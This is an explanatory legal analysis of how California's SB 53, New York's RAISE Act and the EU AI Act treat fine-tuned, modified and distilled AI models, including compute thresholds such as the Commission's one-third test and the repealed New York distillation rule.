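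Neither act defines "substantially modified". Each large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. A developer could base that decision on added compute, a change in test results, new types of output or some combination. The framework must also set out the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so an obvious criterion would be whether a modification might take the model past one of those thresholds.

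A test of this kind can catch changes that a count of operations misses. Suppose a developer uses 10^22 operations to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. This would barely change the model's total, but the new version may well be substantially modified. Conversely, a much longer run that only improves the model's grammar in several languages might not require a new report.

The disadvantage is that developers write their own test. They have some reason to keep it vague, since a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. New York may allow less vagueness, because its framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas California's only has to describe how the developer approaches it. A developer can change its criteria later,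 but if this materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Frontier developers below the revenue line must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish any criteria.

According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53, from July 2025, would have made developers explain in their protocols when a modification was large enough to require additional risk assessments as well as a new transparency report. The enacted version mentions only the disclosures. A large developer therefore has to summarize the assessments it carries out under its framework, but the clause on modified versions does not itself require new assessments.

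The duty to report can also apply to some modifiers on the own-compute reading. A person becomes a frontier developer by training one sufficiently large model, and the transparency rule refers to "an existing frontier model" without requiring that the model be the developer's own. Suppose a company has trained a 2 × 10^26 model and then downloads a competitor's frontier model, fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations and offers it to customers. The company is already a frontier developer because of its first model, so if its changes to the competitor's model are substantial, the literal text requires a report on that version as well. B made the same change but has never trained a large model, so it would have no such duty on this reading.

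When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's interface, the developer makes the customized version available to that customer, which fits the act's definition of deploying a model. If thousands of customers each upload their own examples, the developer could in theory owe thousands of transparency reports. To avoid this, the developer needs its criteria for a substantial modification to exclude ordinary customer fine-tuning.

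The transparency rule separately mentions "substantially" modified versions, which would be unnecessary if every fine-tuned version counted as a new frontier model. The better view is therefore that a lightly modified version needs no transparency report. Even on the whole-model reading, B might then have to report safety incidents but not publish anything when it released its version.

### SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning

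SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, had a clearer rule for modifiers. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) set a fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. It defined "developer" to include anyone who fine-tuned a covered model beyond those amounts, so it was clear who had the duties.

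SB 1047 had to specify how much fine-tuning would make the resulting model someone else's responsibility, because the bill made developers responsible for more than their own releases. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for the risks of later modifications. The developer also had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives", which included some fine-tuned copies, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

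The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from June of that year, criticized an earlier version because responsibility "switches over" to the modifier only after fine-tuning with nearly a third of the original compute. Until then, the original developer had to guarantee the safety of whatever others made from its model, which the committee doubted was possible. The analysis cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications according to which GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had reported that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that training data.

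The criticism covers any rule that applies only after a large amount of compute is added, including the Commission's one-third test, because a small amount can change how a model behaves. This does not mean every small change is dangerous. The committee responded by letting a state body adjust the thresholds by regulation from 2027, once there was better evidence about how much fine-tuning could make a safe model unsafe.

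Legislators added the $10 million condition after the June analysis. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the condition would not have changed which fine-tuned models became covered models unless prices fell by more than half. But legislators also put the condition into the definition of a derivative. Read literally, the definitions made a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million neither a covered model nor a derivative. On that reading, B's $7,000 of fine-tuning would have produced a version for which neither B nor the original developer had duties.

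SB 1047 would not have covered C's model either. Its fine-tuning threshold applied only to models that were already covered, and C started from one below 10^26 operations. C also used less than the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Even if C's training had been added to the original, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $77 million, and SB 1047 required a cost of more than $100 million. SB 53 made the gap in C's case easier to see, because C's model now clearly counts as a frontier model, but it did not create the gap by dropping the fine-tuning threshold.

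The obvious sources do not explain why legislators dropped the threshold. Fine-tuning is missing from both the California Assembly's list of ways SB 53 was narrowed during 2025 and the Future of Privacy Forum's list of controversial provisions that the bill left out. A likely reason is that the threshold had lost its main purpose, which was to mark the point at which responsibility for a model passes to someone else. SB 53 does not require developers to take reasonable care over what others make from their models, so there is less need to define that point.

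In a letter quoted in the Assembly's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that SB 53 ignored the companies that adapt and fine-tune models. They asked for a statement that a frontier developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted text has no such statement. It repeatedly refers to a developer's own frontier models, for example in the duty to report incidents, but it is unclear whether a heavily modified copy of a published model still counts as the developer's own. New York's act partly addresses the problem, because it preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that another person is responsible for a harm.

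### Who can clarify the rule

In California, only the legislature or the courts can settle which reading is correct. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations on the definitions have no force until the legislature adopts them. The July version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the September amendments replaced that power with the department's advisory role. Still, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, and a case against a large modifier would force a court to choose a reading.

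The department's criteria are early determination, simplicity and outside verification, and a rule based on the modifier's own compute does well on the first two. A transparency report published under SB 53 suggests that a model exceeds 10^26 operations, so a company in B's position may get some indication from the original developer. C would get none, because its starting model was below the threshold and needed no report. The department must follow a federal definition if Congress or a federal agency adopts one that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

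New York can act faster because the new office within its Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". Davis Polk expects these rules to go through public notice and comment. The office could not rewrite the definition of a frontier developer, but it could issue a rule on how to interpret that definition for companies that further train someone else's model. From 1 January 2028, the office must also include any changes it recommends to the law in its annual reports.

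The office could learn about modified models more directly by asking each large frontier developer which model it started from and how much compute it added, since the office decides what information these companies must include in their disclosure statements. The act also lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed statements, which would show whether any company known mainly for modifying other developers' models considers itself covered.

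An interpretation from New York would not bind California, so a regulation in New York and a court decision in California could give the same sentence different meanings. A company that offers a modified model in both states would then have to comply with the broader interpretation.

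## The EU: when a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Act does not specify when a company that changes an existing model becomes a provider itself, so the European Commission's guidelines set the one-third test for this.

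### The gap in the AI Act

The Act mentions modified models only in its recitals, the opening paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but impose no duties of their own. According to recital 97, people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". Under recital 109, the provider's duties should then cover only the modification. No article specifies how large a change must be to create a new model. Article 25's rule on substantial modifications covers high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, and not general-purpose models.

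Negotiators developed the rules for models hastily in the last weeks of the talks, according to MLex's *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*. The article also cites Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who reads the rules narrowly. On his reading, fine-tuning would shift significant duties only if it made the resulting application high-risk. By December 2024 the Commission was preparing guidance on which duties pass to companies that fine-tune models (Bertuzzi 2024, *EU Commission to issue guidance on legal responsibilities for AI model fine-tuning*).

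In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg consider whether recital 109 means only that original providers have limited duties when they modify their own models, or that anyone who modifies a model may become its provider. They favor the broader reading because an original provider often doesn't know what others do with its model, and because the recital's reference to duties along the value chain would be pointless if only one company had any. They add that if modifiers could never become providers, a company could fine-tune an advanced model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the risks of the result. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) also supports the broader reading, by combining recital 97 with the Act's definition of a provider.

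### A significant change and the one-third test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This approach builds on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

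Because such a change is hard to measure, the Commission adds an "indicative criterion" based on training compute:

compute used for the modification ÷ compute used for the original model > 1/3

The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier that trained all the parameters would reach it after training on about 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion.

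It is unclear how much room the word "indicative" leaves for exceptions. The guidelines expressly allow exceptions in both directions to the 10^23 FLOP threshold that identifies general-purpose models, but they have no such paragraph for modifiers. In the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes a provider when it crosses the one-third threshold and also materially changes the model's generality or raises concerns about systemic risk. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, the trigger is the significant change itself. The European Commission's general FAQ, by contrast, says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

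The guidelines themselves are best read as treating a significant change in the model as the test, and compute as evidence of that change. On that reading, a company that used 40% of the original compute to little effect could argue that it was not a provider. A company that used only 10% but made the model far better at chemistry could be one, though the Commission would find it awkward to fine that company after publishing that FAQ.

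A modifier must also place its version on the EU market. It can do this by offering the model for download, providing access through an interface or building it into an app. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A bank that fine-tuned a model to help decide on loans could therefore meet this condition without releasing the model to anyone.

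### From fixed thresholds to a share of the original

In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, published an earlier version of the one-third test for public comment in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. That version used a third of the legal thresholds, so the amounts were the same for every model in a category.

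| Question | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that indicates a general-purpose model | More than 10^22 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP |
| When does the modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model become a provider? | Above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Above a third of the original model's compute |
| When does the modifier of a systemic-risk model become a provider? | Above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Above a third of the original model's compute |
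| What if the modification takes the total past 10^25 FLOP? | The modifier becomes a provider if it knows, or should know, the original compute | No separate rule |
| Does a provider's own later training create a new model? | Yes, above the same fixed amounts | No |

For most models, the final rule is much more lenient than the draft. If the original model took 10^24 FLOP to train, the draft would have made a modifier a provider after adding about 0.3% of that compute. The final threshold for the same model is about 100 times higher.

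The Commission defends a relative threshold by pointing out that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Under the draft, someone who fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters could have used about 500 billion tokens before reaching 3 × 10^21 FLOP. With 100 billion parameters, the limit would have been 5 billion tokens. A relative threshold removes this difference because the number of parameters cancels out of the ratio.

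The number of tokens a modifier can add before reaching the one-third threshold depends on how much data the original model was trained on. If two models have the same size but one was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion, a modifier can add 1 trillion tokens to the first and 5 trillion to the second. One could justify this difference by arguing that new text changes a model less the more text it has already been trained on, but the Commission does not make that argument.

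The Commission also does not explain why it chose a third rather than, say, a quarter. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which predates the draft, lists arbitrariness among the drawbacks of such thresholds. It also warns that modifiers could stop just below the line or arrange their training to use less compute. Every numerical threshold has these problems, but stopping at 33% protects a company less here because the Commission can still look for a significant change. The paper also considers a threshold based on fine-tuning data as a share of the original data, which equals the Commission's ratio for ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters.

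### When the original compute is unknown

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so a modifier may be unable to calculate a third of it. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third threshold with a fixed amount. For an original model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. These amounts resemble the draft's thresholds, although the one for other models is ten times higher than in the draft.

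The substitutes in effect treat the original as if it had only just entered its category. The further it actually is above that minimum, the stricter the substitute becomes compared with a true third:

| Original compute (FLOP) | Category | A third of it (FLOP) | Substitute (FLOP) | Substitute is stricter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 | General-purpose | 6.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 2 times |
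| 5 × 10^24 | General-purpose | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 50 times |
| 2 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 times |
| 10^26 | Systemic-risk | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 times |

If the 5 × 10^24 FLOP model has 100 billion active parameters, a modifier that knows the original compute can train on about 2.8 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, but one that doesn't know it reaches the threshold at about 56 billion. Training on 56 billion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $23,000 at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, so a small company could become a provider merely because it didn't know the original model's compute.

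The substitute can also be too lenient. If the Commission designated a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP as a systemic risk, a third of its training compute would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but a modifier that did not know the model's training compute could use 2.5 times as much before becoming a provider.

A rough estimate will often be enough to avoid the substitute. A company that adds 10^23 FLOP only has to show that training the original model took at least 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the weights are open, it may be able to do this from the parameter count and the model card.

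The original model's compute is harder to find when the model is closed. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers must record their computational resources in technical documentation that the AI Office can request. The FAQ's list of what they must tell companies building on the model includes its architecture and parameters, but not its compute or the number of training tokens. A modifier could therefore face a threshold 50 times stricter because it lacks a figure that the original provider has already calculated. The Commission could fix most of this problem by asking providers to share that figure, or at least a lower bound, with companies that modify their models.

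### Who counts as a modifier

A modifier must be separate from the original provider and not working on its behalf. If a developer hires a contractor to fine-tune its own model, the contractor's work counts as the developer's. If a retailer hires the same contractor to fine-tune someone else's model and then offers the result under its own name, the retailer rather than the contractor could become a provider, because the Act's definition covers anyone who has a model developed for them.

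It is less certain who counts as the provider when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface. In a footnote, the European Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment and suggests that control over the model's weights may be an important factor. Since the original developer normally keeps the weights, the fine-tuning would probably count as the developer's own work, and the customer would not become a provider however much compute it used. But control of the weights is only one factor, so the footnote leaves room to argue that the customer does become a provider, because the customer chooses the data and may be the only one who knows its intended effect.

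The Commission treats later training by a model's original provider very differently from modifications by others. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, and everything the provider or its contractors do to the model afterward to be part of the same model, even after release. It takes this broad view because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Under the draft, large modifications by the provider would have created a distinct model with its own documentation and risk assessment.

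Suppose a provider trains its own model further, adding 50% to the original compute. It has to update its documentation and, if the model has systemic risk, continue to assess and reduce the risks. If another company did the same training, it would become the provider of a new model. The two are treated differently, even though the resulting models could be identical, because the original provider is already responsible for its model's whole lifecycle. The original provider's later training still counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so it must keep track of the total after release.

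A company can also become a provider without reaching a third of the original compute. Suppose a developer supplies its model outside the EU and clearly excludes any use on the EU market. If another company builds that model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission considers the second company the model's provider, even if it hasn't modified the model. Hacker and Holweg would also count companies as providers if they put their own name on someone else's model in a way that suggests they helped develop it. They base this on an analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems, but the guidelines contain no such rule for models.

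### What a new provider must do

A modifier that stays below the threshold normally has no duties as a model provider, though it may have separate duties if it builds an AI system with the model. Above the threshold, its duties depend mainly on whether the original was a systemic-risk model.

If it was not, and the total stays below 10^25 FLOP, the modifier must:

- document its changes, both for the authorities and for companies that build on the modified model
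- have a policy for complying with copyright law in the data it used for the modification
- publish a summary of that data
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

A modifier that releases its version under a genuinely free and open-source license does not need the documentation or the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. If a company took a 3 × 10^24 FLOP model and trained it on medical text using another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the original compute, it would have to account for the medical text but not for the trillions of tokens the original developer used.

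The duties are much heavier if the original was a systemic-risk model. The European Commission presumes that the modified version also matches the most advanced models, so the modifier takes on all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, from risk assessment to protection against theft. In the draft guidelines, the AI Office stated that the modifier must redo the risk assessment for the modified model. The final guidelines omit that sentence, but they limit only the documentation, copyright and data-summary duties to the modification. Limiting the risk assessment in the same way would make little sense, since a dangerous ability may come from the original training and the modification together.

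The modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that plans a large enough training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures. Like any provider, the modifier can contest the presumption, but it must comply with the duties while the Commission considers its argument. It cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safety measures.

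The two companies can also have different deadlines. If the original provider's model was on the market before August 2025, that provider may have until August 2027 to comply. A modifier that releases a new version today probably can't use that grace period, because its version wasn't on the market before the cutoff.

### A modification that takes a model past 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the 10^25 threshold for presumed systemic risk, and another company modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The Commission's rules count the compute used to produce the original weights, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original model, which may be too little to make the second company a provider. The Act requires the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP to notify the Commission, and the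 modified model may not have a provider.

The argument for excluding the added compute to keep the total below the threshold is weak. It relies on Recital 111 counting training "prior to deployment", as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, and on the original model already being in use when the modifier began. But the modified version was not yet in use, and the recital explicitly names fine-tuning.

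The original developer almost certainly does not have to notify, because its model remains at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company's independent training is not part of that model's lifecycle. If the developer had added the 2 × 10^24 FLOP itself, it would have had to notify.

The modifier is below the one-third line, so it has to notify only if its work still produced a significant change. One reason to think the change was significant is that the Act presumes the new version has the capabilities of the most advanced models, but did not presume this of the original. However, the threshold applies to a model's total compute, not to how much the last stage changed the model, and a 22% increase might make little difference to what the model can do.

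The draft would have settled the matter by making a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if its training took the total past 10^25 FLOP and it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original compute. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the systemic risks, because the original provider had no duty to do so. Hacker and Holweg supported the rule because it would stop companies from avoiding the duties by dividing development among themselves. The final guidelines drop the rule without explanation, and a modifier could argue that the Commission rejected it.

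If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, a substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP applies. It has used 60 times that amount, so it becomes a provider and has a duty to notify. But it can't know that it has this duty, because it can't calculate the total compute. If the modifier does know the original compute, it can see that the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't become a provider because the compute it used is below its own threshold.

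The gap is fairly narrow for a single modification. It affects only original models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because taking a smaller model past 10^25 requires more than a third of the original model's compute. The total can reach about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, although several modifiers in a row could go further. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal study of the Act and the guidelines, finds that the treatment of fine-tuning along the value chain may create loopholes, and this gap seems to be one.

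Under the current guidelines, a modifier that knows the original compute probably does not have to notify. The Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk, but it would still have to identify a provider to carry out the duties. Restoring the draft's rule would be the simplest solution. Company C's situation under California's law is similar, because a modified model can be a frontier model there without having a frontier developer.

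### Small modifications and large risks

Scholars mainly criticize the one-third threshold as too high. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that a third "may initially seem too high" and expect very few modifications to exceed it. But they object mainly to using compute alone, because a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model behave in unexpected and harmful ways. They were writing about the April draft but described its threshold as a third of the compute originally used to develop the model. The Commission adopted that rule only later, so their criticism fits the final text even better than the draft.

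One proposal is to keep the compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong because of the modification. If the check found major risks, the modifier would become a provider regardless of compute. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot on conspiracy theories or hate speech could then count as a provider even if the training run was very short.

Their proposal would also cover changes that involve no training, such as adding a system that looks up documents for the model when a user asks a question. Hacker and Holweg see little need for new duties if the documents come from an ordinary company archive, but they would expect major risks if the documents came from a nuclear oversight agency. The Commission's ratio would be zero in both cases.

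The AI Office was less concerned about small modifications. In the draft guidelines, it assumed that no existing downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk. The final guidelines omit this claim, but they justify the one-third threshold partly on the ground that an original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications. This implies that the original provider should consider smaller ones in its own risk assessment. That is sensible for systemic-risk models, because the original provider can foresee that someone will try to remove its model's safeguards and is better equipped than the modifier to test what would happen. But providers of ordinary general-purpose models do not have to assess systemic risks, so this approach does not cover a dangerous modification of a model below 10^25 FLOP.

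Consequence scanning also has drawbacks. Every company that fine-tuned a model would need to run the check, and two companies could reach different conclusions about the same change. A company that became a provider this way would often have to do little more than write documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a data summary, none of which makes a harmful model much safer. The proposal is more convincing for modifiers of systemic-risk models, who would have to test their versions and reduce the risks. Hacker and Holweg also argue that modifiers may be liable for harm under product-liability and tort law even if they are not providers under the AI Act.

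Others might object that the threshold is too low, since a third of the compute for a 10^23 FLOP model costs only about $23,000 at 2024 prices and a young company may struggle with even limited paperwork. Hacker and Holweg recognize a legal argument that supports this objection: Article 25 covers only high-risk systems, which suggests that legislators wanted original providers to bear most of the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission answers that a modifier of an ordinary model has to account only for its own changes. This is reasonable when the modifier knows the original compute, but less so when it has to use the substitute.

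### Legal force, revision and enforcement

The Act is binding but the guidelines are not, so the Court of Justice could hold that a modifier becomes a provider after a much smaller change than the guidelines require, or only after a larger one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that this uncertainty affects how companies divide the risk, and suggests that original providers and their licensees address the question in their contracts.

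The Commission has said it may change its approach as technology and the market evolve. It described the one-third test as primarily forward-looking, because few modifications were large enough to meet it in 2025. It can amend or withdraw the guidelines without new legislation. Changing the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the Act requires a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. That would also automatically change the substitute for systemic-risk models.

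The July 2025 guidelines still appear to be in force. The European Commission's page listed no later version in May 2026. A July legal update by Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a misprint for 18 July 2025.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether any modifier has notified the Commission since then. Few would have to, because even for a 10^25 FLOP original, a modifier would need to add more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, costing about $2.3 million at 2024 prices. A modifier that becomes a provider does not have to notify the Commission if its version is not a systemic-risk model, so some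 modifiers could have become providers even if none has notified.

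## Distillation: when a model is trained on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and therefore cheaper to run. It can learn abilities that took a lot of compute to create, even though its own training takes very little. A threshold based on the student's compute may not cover it. New York passed a rule for such models in 2025 and dropped it three months later.

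### Matching probabilities and copying text

One form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 7%, and share the rest among thousands of other tokens. Ordinary training would use only the fact that the next word was "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities also contain the information that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and "banana" is not, so the student learns more from each token. A common measure of the gap between the two models is:

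gap = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. The gap is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical, and training adjusts the student's parameters to shrink it. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which usually requires having its weights.

The other form requires only the teacher's text output. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects the answers and fine-tunes the student on them as if people had written them. Anyone who can use a model through an interface can do this, although the terms of service often forbid using the answers to train competing models.

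A student model can sometimes surpass its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related technique called kickstarting, in which a new model learns from trained models but can later outperform them.

### Three amounts of compute

A distilled model depends on the compute used to train the teacher, generate the data and train the student. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 200 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens, uses it to generate 10 billion tokens, and then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on those tokens.

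| Stage | Calculation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Generating the data | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^10 | 4 × 10^21 |
| Training the student | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^21 |

Generating the data and training the student together take 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of the states' 10^26 threshold. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, this would cost about $4,000. Training the teacher took about 20,000 times as much compute, so the legal result depends almost entirely on whether the teacher's training counts.

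Matching probabilities on the same number of tokens takes about the same compute, because the teacher must process each token even when it generates none. Discarding answers increases the compute needed. If the developer keeps only one answer in four, generation takes 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly nine times as much as training the student.

Ten billion tokens are enough to teach particular skills to a student that has already learned language, but far too few to train a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch. That might take 10 trillion tokens and 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher also supplied its probabilities for every token, that would add 4 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 5.8 × 10^24, still less than 6% of the state threshold.

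### New York's 2025 rule

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, covered some distilled models regardless of how many operations their training took. A student counted as a frontier model if it met three conditions:

- Its teacher was itself trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million.
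- The student was smaller than the teacher but had "similar or equivalent capabilities".
- The compute cost for the student exceeded $5 million.

The case for such a rule is that a student with the teacher's abilities also poses many of the teacher's risks. Without it, a company could train a very large model, keep it in-house and release only a distilled version that falls below the threshold. Unlike a pure compute test, the rule excluded students that turned out much weaker than their teachers.

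The $5 million condition was hard to meet. The act defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at average published cloud prices, which seems to leave out the cost of generating the data. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 operations, enough to train the 30-billion-parameter student on 40 trillion tokens. Even if compute cost twice as much, the student could train on 20 trillion tokens before reaching $5 million. Training the student in the example would have cost only about $1,300.

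The words "final training run" also suggest that if a student model began as someone else's model, the cost of the earlier training would not have counted. Most distillation of this kind would therefore have fallen outside the rule, however capable the resulting model was.

The wording left other gaps. The teacher had to qualify through its own compute, so a model distilled from a distilled model was not covered. A student as large as its teacher was not covered either. The definition included only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples, so a developer could have argued that using the teacher to score the student's attempts in reinforcement learning was not distillation. The act also did not specify how to decide whether two models had similar capabilities.

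The $5 million figure was part of the definition of a large developer in the New York State Senate's earlier text, but it was moved during the bill's passage. In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, readers of the blogger Zvi compared that text with the later one and found that the earlier definition of a frontier model covered any model distilled from a large enough teacher, however little the distillation cost. One reader gave the example of a hedge fund intern spending a couple of hundred dollars to distill a published model. Under the earlier text, a company that already counted as a large developer would have needed a safety protocol for such a model. Cooley's description of the repealed rule omits the $5 million condition for distilled models, so it fits the earlier text better than the one Hochul signed.

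### Whether the rule caught start-ups

Eden calls the rule a "knowledge distillation trap". He imagines a start-up that has raised $30 million and spends $5 million of it on distillation. He argues that it would then have to write safety protocols for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, review them every year and keep records for five years.

The signed text does not support this. It treated a student model that cost more than $5 million as a frontier model, but it imposed duties only on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Eden's start-up would have needed about 20 such distillations to reach that total, and it could not have afforded them. Eden describes large developers as companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The governor and legislature had agreed to adopt that test later, and it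 would also have excluded his start-up.

The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions that promotes open-source AI, made the same mistake in its campaign against the bill. It told readers that the act applied to any developer that spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or a model distilled from one.

Zvi, who supported the bill, gave an account closer to its text. He argued that it would affect only a handful of companies and none of the 9,000 New York start-ups that an industry group had claimed it would drive out. He also asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many distilled models would meet the conditions. The answer was probably none at the time, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku a possible exception. The projection for 2029 was about six American companies training frontier models and another six spending more than $5 million on distillation. This is weak evidence,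 but the low number fits the act's wording. The six companies distilling models would also have had duties only if their total spending on frontier models passed $100 million.

The AI Alliance had a better, though exaggerated, argument about the developers of teacher models. It objected that an open-source developer would have to assess the risks of every smaller model that others distilled from its own. The act did require a large developer to describe how it tested whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, and a developer has little control over what others distill from its model once they can download the weights. But that part of the testing duty covered only student models that were frontier models themselves, although the developer also had to consider misuse and modification more generally. The act also did not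 hold a developer responsible for harm caused by others unless the harm was foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

### Why New York dropped the rule

Nobody involved seems to have given a public reason for removing the distillation rule specifically. Hochul signed the act on condition that the legislature amend it. Her signing memo, reproduced in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, mentions standardized frameworks, incident reports and a new office, but not distillation. The memo does allow a developer to explain the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company has modified the model involved in an incident.

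The rule most likely disappeared when New York copied California's definitions. National Law Review reports that Hochul wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", though it gives this as the reason for the new revenue test. The amending bill repealed and replaced the entire original article, so legislators could leave out the distillation rule without having to reject it on its merits.

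They may also have had a practical reason. The amended act imposes some duties on frontier developers of any size, so keeping the distillation rule might have imposed duties on a start-up with a single $5 million student model. That would have made Eden's objection much stronger. No one appears to have made this argument at the time.

On a literal reading, the rule may briefly have been in force. The text that Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 was to take effect 90 days after it became law, on 19 March 2026. She signed the amendment, which set an effective date of 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026.

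### Distilled models under the current state laws

Neither state's law now mentions distillation. The law firm A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* compared the December text of New York's law with California's SB 53 and noted that SB 53 did not explicitly cover distilled models. The teacher's compute therefore counts toward the student's total only if distillation is a "material modification" that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model".

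Training a student from scratch is most naturally seen as creating a separate model rather than modifying the teacher. The teacher's weights stay the same, and the student has its own original training run.

There are arguments on the other side. New York's original act used the phrase "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", so the same legislature had described distillation as something a developer applies to the teacher. One could also argue that legislators dropped the separate rule because they thought the new phrase "other material modifications" already covered it. In California, the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally would support a broad reading of the phrase.

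These arguments are not strong enough. A developer may apply distillation to a teacher model, but this does not modify the teacher. The legislature also deleted an explicit rule, which is better evidence that it no longer wanted the rule than that it had found another way to express it. Carrying over a model's compute to any model that learns from its output would also have a strange result. Frontier models have written a good deal of the text now on the web, so almost any new model trained on web text could be a frontier model.

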